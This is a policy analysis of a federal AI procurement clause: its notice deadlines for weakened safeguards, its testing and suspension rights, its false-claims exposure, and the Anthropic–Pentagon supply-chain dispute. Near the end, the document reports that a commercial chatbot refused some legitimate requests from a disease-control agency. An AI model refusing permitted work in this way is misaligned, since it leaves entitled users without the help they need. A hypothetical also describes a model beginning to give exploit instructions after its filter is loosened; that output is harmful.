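| A material change that weakens safeguards, increases bias or makes answers worse | Within 7 days |
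| The developer plans to retire a model | 5 business days after the developer's notice |
| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours after the contractor knows of it |
| A security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The seven-day rule is the most relevant to safety. It covers any "material change that materially increases" biased output, decreases "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints," or makes the model less truthful or less capable. Using "material" twice gives a contractor two chances to decide that a change is too small to report. The rule also allows the contractor to send the notice after the change, so the agency's staff may use the weakened model for days before the notice arrives.

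The rule also covers only one way that a model can become more dangerous. If an update made a model much better at hacking but didn't change its safeguards, none of the three triggers would apply. The 30-day rule might apply, but only if the update counted as a new model.

The incident reporting requirement is similarly narrow, covering only incidents that affect an LLM used in the contract and might expose or alter government data or block access to it. OpenAI would probably not have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under this clause, since it involved an unreleased model.

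Contractors must also disclose whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, MeriTalk reports. This could reveal censorship built into a Chinese model. Read literally, the condition also covers changes an American company makes to comply with European law. Most large developers sell in Europe, so the GSA may receive many uninformative disclosures.

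Another provision would help an agency supervise AI agents. A system that works through several steps must give the agency a summary of the steps it records. The contractor does not have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

### Testing, suspension and suppliers

The government may run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. An agency could test whether a chatbot will help with cyberattacks, or ask the Commerce Department's testing center to do it. But the product would usually be on sale already, and the clause does not entitle the agency to the results of the developer's own tests for dangerous capabilities. Few agencies have the staff to repeat those tests.

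The government can also suspend its use of the model "at any time." The final clause is stricter on this point than the June draft, which allowed suspension only until the contractor had fixed the performance problems. A suspension protects the agency and its data but doesn't stop the developer from selling the model to other customers.

A contractor must pass the clause's requirements on to suppliers that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI, as far as they handle government data. It must use "best efforts" to check those suppliers and remains responsible for compliance. Contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign ownership and control on to developers of "fully open" models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights. This exception does not cover models with published weights but secret training data. That distinction is reasonable, since outsiders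 can look for foreign interference more easily when they can see how the developer trained the model.

### How the drafts got narrower

The GSA published its first draft on March 6, 2026, as part of a planned refresh, and allowed two weeks for comments. In FedScoop's *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*, Kelsey Hayes, a government contracts lawyer, said she had never seen a change "as substantive as this" attempted through a schedule modification. The GSA extended the comment deadline to April 3 and published a revised draft in the Federal Register on June 17.

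| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "AI capabilities" | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM must be a material feature and handle government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for American LLMs | Preference for American LLMs |
| Suppliers | Contractor responsible for every AI provider | Separate clauses for four types of supplier | Duties for suppliers that handle government data |
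| Incident reports | 1 to 72 hours | 72 hours, even with no effect on government data | 72 hours, if government data may be affected |
| Political bias | Both "unbiased AI principles" | Both principles, in detail | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

The March draft could have made models less safe by stating that a system "must not refuse to produce data or outputs" because of its vendor's "discretionary policies." Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* links this to Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic had refused to allow their use in lethal autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of Americans. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* objected that safety mechanisms are built into a model during training and cannot easily be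 removed for one customer. The June draft dropped the government's license to use AI for "any lawful Government purpose," and accounts of the final clause mention no ban on refusals.

But the final clause also dropped some useful disclosure. The March draft would have required contractors to disclose how developers trained their models and what the systems' limitations were, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). The government could also have requested documentation consistent with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause For Schedule Contracts* (2026). Accounts of the final clause describe a much narrower right to documents about the unbiased AI principles.

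Industry asked for most of the narrowing. More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that firms providing ordinary commercial services could not comply and that the clause should apply mainly to the companies that develop LLMs. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable, because those developers may have no relationship with the contractor using their model. Nvidia wrote that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship," and the GSA largely adopted that approach.

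That approach makes sense for data protection, because a developer that never sees an agency's data cannot leak it. But it works poorly for safety, because the developer knows the most about a model's dangerous capabilities whether or not it handles a customer's data, and the final clause may not require it to share that knowledge.

According to Mondaq, the final clause still refers to the June draft's four types of supplier but no longer defines them or includes their separate clauses.

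### What critics still object to

Palantir, a data analysis company with large government contracts, had asked the GSA to withdraw the clause. Other critics were fairly pleased with the revised clause. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the cuts to the political-bias language with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). The GSA had also adopted a test close to hers for which records of the government's AI use deserve protection. But she noted that the agency was limited in what it could change while the executive order remained in force.

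The sentence about accuracy and objectivity closely follows the order's first principle. The GSA removed the detailed neutrality rules that came from the second, but contractors must still provide documents and testing methods related to both principles on request.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the final clause a significant improvement that would do much less harm than the earlier drafts. He warned that officials could still read "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly to pressure a vendor. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. The phrase might let officials reject a vendor because they disliked its model's answers.

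McSherry's objection is stronger because the clause combines an undefined test with a right to suspend use at any time. A vendor with a large federal contract may change its model to avoid a dispute it could never win. The clause also weakens the safety provisions, because if officials suspended a model after testing it for both safety and ideology, outsiders could not easily tell which result led to the decision.

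The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, saw many improvements but said parts of the clause could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. A GSA spokesperson told critics that the agency had been "highly collaborative" and had worked to reduce duplicate duties and make the clause easier to follow in commercial practice. The reply fairly describes the changes to incident reporting and supplier duties, but it does not answer McSherry's question. The GSA could still define the phrase in the formal rulemaking, which has no date yet.

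### A reseller and a loosened safeguard

Suppose the Labor Department uses a GSA contract to buy a chatbot from Harbor Systems, a fictional reseller. The chatbot runs on a model from Calder AI, a fictional developer, and Calder's servers process the department's questions. On March 1, 2027, Calder loosens a filter, and the chatbot starts giving instructions for exploiting software flaws, which it used to refuse to do.

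Calder handles government data, so Harbor should have passed the clause's requirements on to it, including the duty to report such changes. If Calder tells Harbor on March 3, Harbor must notify the contracting officer by March 8 if the seven-day period starts with the change, or by March 10 if it starts when Harbor learns of it. It is unclear from published accounts of the clause which is correct, so the earlier date is safer. Once notified, the department can test the chatbot, suspend it or keep using it.

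If Calder says nothing, the department may never find out, because Harbor cannot report a change it does not know about. A small reseller may lack the bargaining power to make a large developer promise prompt notices. If Harbor discovers the change through its own testing, it must notify the department. If it then realizes on March 15 that it has missed a deadline, and the failure is a material violation, it must report the violation by March 18.

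If Harbor ran the model on its own servers, Calder would not handle any government data, so the clause would not apply to Calder. But Calder could not change Harbor's copy without Harbor's help, so Harbor would at least know when it was installing a new version. A complete replacement of the model on March 1 would have required notice by January 30.

The public would not see these notices, because they go to the contracting officer and the clause does not require anyone to publish them. A hospital using the same Calder model would get no warning, and neither would another federal agency unless the Labor Department passed the information on. A journalist could request Harbor's notice under the Freedom of Information Act, but Harbor would probably claim it was confidential business information. California's law might require Calder to publish a report, but only if the looser filter made the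 model a substantially modified version.

### Termination and false claims

An agency can terminate a contract for cause if the contractor seriously breaches it. The government records such terminations in a database that officials check before making later awards. The contractor may also have to pay for removing the model from the agency's systems. The GSA capped that payment at 25% of the value of the affected order, so Harbor would owe at most $600,000 on a $2.4 million order.

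A contractor that hides a violation risks much more under the False Claims Act, which applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false or fraudulent payment claim to the government. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so Harbor could not protect itself by refusing to read Calder's notices. The government can recover three times its losses, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. If Harbor hid the loosened filter and submitted two monthly invoices of $200,000, and a court found the service worthless for those months, Harbor would owe $1.2 million plus penalties. A court would more likely find that the chatbot still had some value and award less.

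In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a claim for payment can be fraudulent if it describes a service but omits the violation of a requirement that is material to the government's decision to pay. The clinic in that case had billed Medicaid for treatment by unlicensed staff. The Court called the materiality standard demanding and said that if the government pays despite knowing about a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An agency that receives late safety notices and keeps paying would therefore weaken any later fraud case against the vendor.

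M-26-04 appears to make such cases easier when they concern political bias, because it directs agencies to treat compliance with the unbiased AI principles as material to payment. The safety notices seem to have no equivalent statement, though the GSA could easily add one. But because the notices have fixed deadlines, it is much easier to prove in court that one was late than that a company failed to use "reasonable efforts" to make its model objective.

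The Justice Department has already applied the act to software security. In 2025 Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines, paid $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold agencies systems with security flaws and misrepresented its compliance with security standards. A developer that gave an agency a misleading system card could face similar allegations.

The False Claims Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%. Employees who suffer retaliation for exposing fraud can get their jobs back with double back pay. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection. An engineer who knows her company lied in a safety report might therefore be better protected if the company sent the report to a federal customer under a contract than if it published the report under the FRONTIER Act.

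### Measured against pre-launch disclosure

The clause gives agencies information they could not reliably get before. They should learn when a vendor weakens a model's safeguards, replaces the model or has a breach that may affect agency data. They can also run their own tests. But agencies get most of this information after a model is on sale, and the clause applies only to models the government buys.

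The largest gap is that the clause does not require developers to report the results of dangerous-capability tests, such as whether a model can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid, even when an agency is about to install that model. An agency may receive a system card covering these subjects under M-26-04, but the developer can leave out whatever it likes. Developers also do not have to publish what they disclose, so customers and researchers see it only if an agency chooses to share it.

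The clause does not cover models that a developer uses only internally, although it could occasionally reveal that one exists. If Harbor wanted to give the Labor Department Calder's next model on its launch day, June 1, it would have to notify the contracting officer by May 2. The department would then know a month ahead that the model was coming, but not what it could do. Harbor could avoid giving early notice by switching the department to the new model a month after everyone else.

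The GSA could fix part of this in the formal rulemaking by requiring the 30-day notice to include the developer's dangerous-capability results and a description of its safeguards. Like other conditions limited to the model an agency is buying, this requirement would be fairly safe in court where it covers dangers connected to the agency's own work.

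## How much influence federal purchasing has over AI developers

An agency can demand safety tests only from a developer that wants its business, so a contract condition's influence depends on what the developer would lose by refusing it. The contracts themselves are worth very little to the largest developers. But a developer that breaks with the government can lose much more than the contract, as Anthropic found in 2026 when it refused terms that the Pentagon wanted.

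### What the contracts are worth

The best-known contracts are four Pentagon agreements from mid-2025. Anthropic's was a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon announced the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government often spends much less than a contract's ceiling, and the table compares each full ceiling with a single year's revenue, so it probably overstates the contracts' share of revenue.

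| Developer | Contract ceiling | Yearly revenue | Ceiling ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $200 million | More than $65 billion | 0.3% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | About $70 billion | 0.3% |
| Google (Alphabet) | $200 million | More than $400 billion | 0.05% |
| xAI | $200 million | About $0.43 billion | 47% |

The revenue figures are rough. The Anthropic and OpenAI figures are recent sales converted to a yearly rate. Reuters reported Anthropic's in August 2026, citing one source, and Axios reported OpenAI's in September, citing unnamed people. An August report put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion, which would raise its share to 0.5%. Google's figure is Alphabet's total revenue for 2025.

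The xAI figure is the weakest because it is four times the $107 million that Bloomberg reported for the third quarter of 2025, and the company has probably grown a lot since then. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, which earns billions of dollars from federal launch contracts, so the government has more influence over xAI than an AI contract alone would give it.

The GSA's agreements add almost nothing to developers' revenue. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered their products for $1 per agency, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. A hundred agencies would have paid each company $100 at most. The companies presumably hoped for full-price sales later, but even those would be modest. If a million federal employees each had a $30-a-month subscription, the developer would earn $360 million a year, about 0.5% of OpenAI's reported revenue.

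These estimates leave out newer agreements whose value is not public, and sales through cloud providers and contractors. Even so, federal business would have to bring in about $3.25 billion a year, 16 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement, to make up 5% of Anthropic's revenue.

Some developers seem to have no federal sales to lose, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Safe Superintelligence, an American laboratory that has concentrated on research. Meta has offered its Llama models to agencies for free. A disclosure duty based on purchasing would miss a laboratory that trained a dangerous model but sold nothing to the government.

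### Clearances, customers and suppliers

Access to classified work is valuable partly because it takes so long to get. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon granted it a Top Secret facility clearance. It was also the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. A company that gives up this position loses a head start that rivals cannot quickly match, along with experience of how intelligence analysts and soldiers use its models.

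A federal ban can also worry private customers. After the government acted against Anthropic, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns about being associated with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not part of the Pentagon.

Contractors and cloud providers add to this influence because they have their own federal business to protect. They may drop a developer to avoid working out where they can still use its models. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, which would go further than the government had claimed. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk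 “Designation”* lists limits that government lawyers conceded in the California case, including that defense contractors could still use Claude, Anthropic's model, for work outside the department.

Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." This is the company's own estimate, and a high figure would help its case, but even a $2 billion loss would be ten times the $200 million ceiling of its Pentagon agreement.

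### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In fall 2025, while discussing a new deployment, it told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data.

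In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Rita Lin summarized the disagreement as one over who decides which uses of an AI tool are safe. The Defense Department said the military, not a private company, should make that decision. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

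At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

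Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump wrote on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some others would have six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Read literally, this covered Amazon and Google, which sell computing power to both Anthropic and the Pentagon. The dispute was over a $200 million agreement, but a ban that broad threatened Anthropic's ability to run its models at all.

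Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it the next day. Yet also on March 4, Emil Michael, the official who had written the main memo against the company, emailed Amodei about new contract language and said "we are very close here." On March 5, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

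### The rulings so far

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The trial court in San Francisco heard the challenge to the social media directives and to the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252. Only the D.C. Circuit could hear the challenge under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
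| March 26 | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked the directives and the section 3252 designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to pause the FASCSA designation |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and approved a permanent injunction |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the FASCSA designation, 2–1 |

In August, Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. She also found the section 3252 designation unlawful. That statute concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a military system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic fit the description. The company could not see the department's prompts or alter a model after delivery. By then the government accepted that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose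 workings are hard to inspect, and argued only that it could not trust Anthropic.

The judge did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and the department could choose another supplier. But she held that the ban was an exercise of sovereign power that went well beyond an ordinary contracting decision. Hegseth had no authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit had viewed the stakes differently since April, when it refused a pause after weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military technology during a conflict, MeriTalk reported. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer warned at the May hearing of a "very real prospect of new red lines." Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that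 distrusted the company could simply stop buying from it.

FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit held, in a majority opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, that training Claude to refuse certain tasks could count as manipulation even if Anthropic meant well. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions about the other statute but said that FASCSA does not require a bad motive.

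Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing to enforce restrictions the department considered unreasonable. Her reading seems better, because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and a restriction written openly into a contract is very different from a hidden flaw. But the majority is right that a model trained to refuse a task could fail when soldiers need it, whatever the developer's reasons.

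The two results can stand together because the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, while the California ruling prevents the agencies it covers from carrying out the president's wider ban. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. As of early December, there is no public sign of a decision.

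### What a developer will give up

Anthropic was willing to lose its federal business over a condition it considered dangerous. It could afford to, because the full ceiling of the Pentagon agreement was only 1.4% of its annualized revenue, which was about $14 billion in February. But it also risked the much larger losses it later described in court. Someone estimating the government's influence from contract values alone would not have predicted either the Pentagon's confidence or Anthropic's refusal.

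Anthropic is only one company, and its rivals behaved differently. Hegseth said other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. A developer that refuses the government's terms can therefore expect a competitor to take its place. This gives the developer more to lose by refusing and does not necessarily make the government's models safer.

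Developers would probably accept a disclosure condition more readily than the demand Anthropic objected to, that it allow uses it thought Claude could not handle safely. Sending existing test results to an agency would cost a company little and would not require it to change its product. Developers would resist more if the agency wanted trade secrets or reports on every model.

The government's need for the best models also limits what it can demand of developers. In April, a month after the designation, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new Mythos model, and news outlets reported that the NSA had begun using it. An agency that refused to buy from any developer with incomplete safety reports might have to forgo the model it most wanted.

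### Purchasing power used for other ends

The Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer restrictions on AI, which is roughly the opposite of what supporters of safety conditions want. It had a legitimate concern that a supplier might limit military operations, but refusing to renew the agreement would have addressed this, and the department's records do not show which milder measures it considered. A president who can require safety reports as a condition of sale can also demand that a developer remove safeguards or stay silent.

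The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes this danger worse for disclosure in particular. Lyskawa (2026), in *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, reports that contractors may become more careful about publicizing disputes with the department. A developer that honestly describes how it trains a model to refuse certain requests could give officials the evidence they need to call the model a supply chain risk. Under the ruling, a safeguard is grounds for exclusion only if the department fears losing a function it considers authorized and necessary, but that standard leaves a lot to the department's judgment.

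The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling turns a defense against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive purchasing tool. CCIA is an interested party, but the distinction it draws is sound. If a vendor fails to provide a safety report, the contract should let the agency reject the bid or end the purchase. It should not let officials punish the vendor's other customers, and a vendor should be able to contest a wider exclusion before it takes effect.

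The government can pressure a developer without a contract, as Anthropic saw again when the June export directive took two of its models offline. But a contract condition is supposed to be predictable. If developers come to see federal sales as a source of unpredictable punishment, some may decide not to enter a market worth 0.3% of revenue, and the condition will not cover them.

### The secure-software precedent

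The government has tried before to raise an industry's standards through its purchases. In May 2021, after Russian hackers inserted malicious code into an update of SolarWinds software that many agencies used, President Biden signed Executive Order 14028. The order directed NIST to publish guidance on secure software development. In September 2022, OMB, the White House budget office, told agencies to use covered software only if its producer attested to following that guidance.

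CISA, the civilian cyber defense agency, released a standard form for the process in March 2024. A company executive, or someone the chief executive had chosen, signed it to confirm that the company protected the systems it used to build its software, tracked where components came from and checked for vulnerabilities. Agencies had to collect the forms for critical software by June 2024 and for other covered software by September. If a company could not confirm one of these practices, it could give the agency a plan for fixing the problem. Companies that preferred outside verification could hire an approved assessor.

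The form probably led some companies to examine their practices, since an executive had to take responsibility for the answers. But there appears to be no public study showing that it reduced breaches, and most companies did not have to submit evidence. An agency that received signed forms from two vendors could not easily tell which one wrote safer software.

President Biden tried to fix this in January 2025 by ordering the government to require supporting evidence and have CISA check it. President Trump dropped those provisions in June 2025. In January 2026, less than two years after the first deadline for collecting attestations, OMB rescinded the attestation requirement itself, calling it burdensome and unproven, and let each agency decide whether to keep using the form.

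An AI disclosure rule based only on a White House memo could disappear as quickly as the software rule did. The software rule was also easier to attack because the evidence of its benefits was weak. Agencies that require AI safety reports should therefore collect test results that they can compare and check. Accepting a signed statement that the developer tested responsibly would repeat the main flaw of the software form. Agencies should also record when a report changes a purchase or reveals a problem.

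### One standard or a separate government product

Supporters of purchasing conditions argue that companies will not want to make two versions of a product, so a standard for the government becomes the standard for everyone. A partial precedent is the GSA's order in the mid-1980s of about 5,000 Ford Tempos with driver's airbags, which gave Ford a reason to install airbags when few cars had them. But airbags became universal only after federal regulation required them, so the order is evidence that government demand can help start a market, but weaker evidence that it can replace a law.

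Companies can make separate versions of software for different customers more easily than they can make separate versions of cars. Cloud companies have long run separate services for government customers, and Anthropic has supplied the Pentagon with a dedicated set of models, Claude Gov, since March 2025. The usage policy for that work allowed some uses that Anthropic's ordinary terms did not, including offensive cyber operations. The commercial version of Claude can detect and sometimes block harmful activity as it happens, while Claude Gov only records risk scores that Anthropic cannot see.

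A separate government version can matter a great deal. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests, and Anthropic had to work with its partners and the government to fix the problem. A disease laboratory has good reasons to ask questions that a chatbot should refuse from the general public. Large vendors will therefore keep separate government products even when they aren't trying to avoid a rule, and conditions on filters, data storage or usage terms will often affect only those products.

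Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to separate between government and commercial versions. If both come from the same underlying model, a finding that it can help design a pathogen is relevant to both. Developing two separate models just to keep test results from an agency would make no commercial sense. A purchasing condition could therefore improve testing across the market, especially if it required developers to test the underlying model before adding safeguards for a particular customer.

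Federal contract conditions would not necessarily give the public more information. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use, but customers elsewhere do not see the results.
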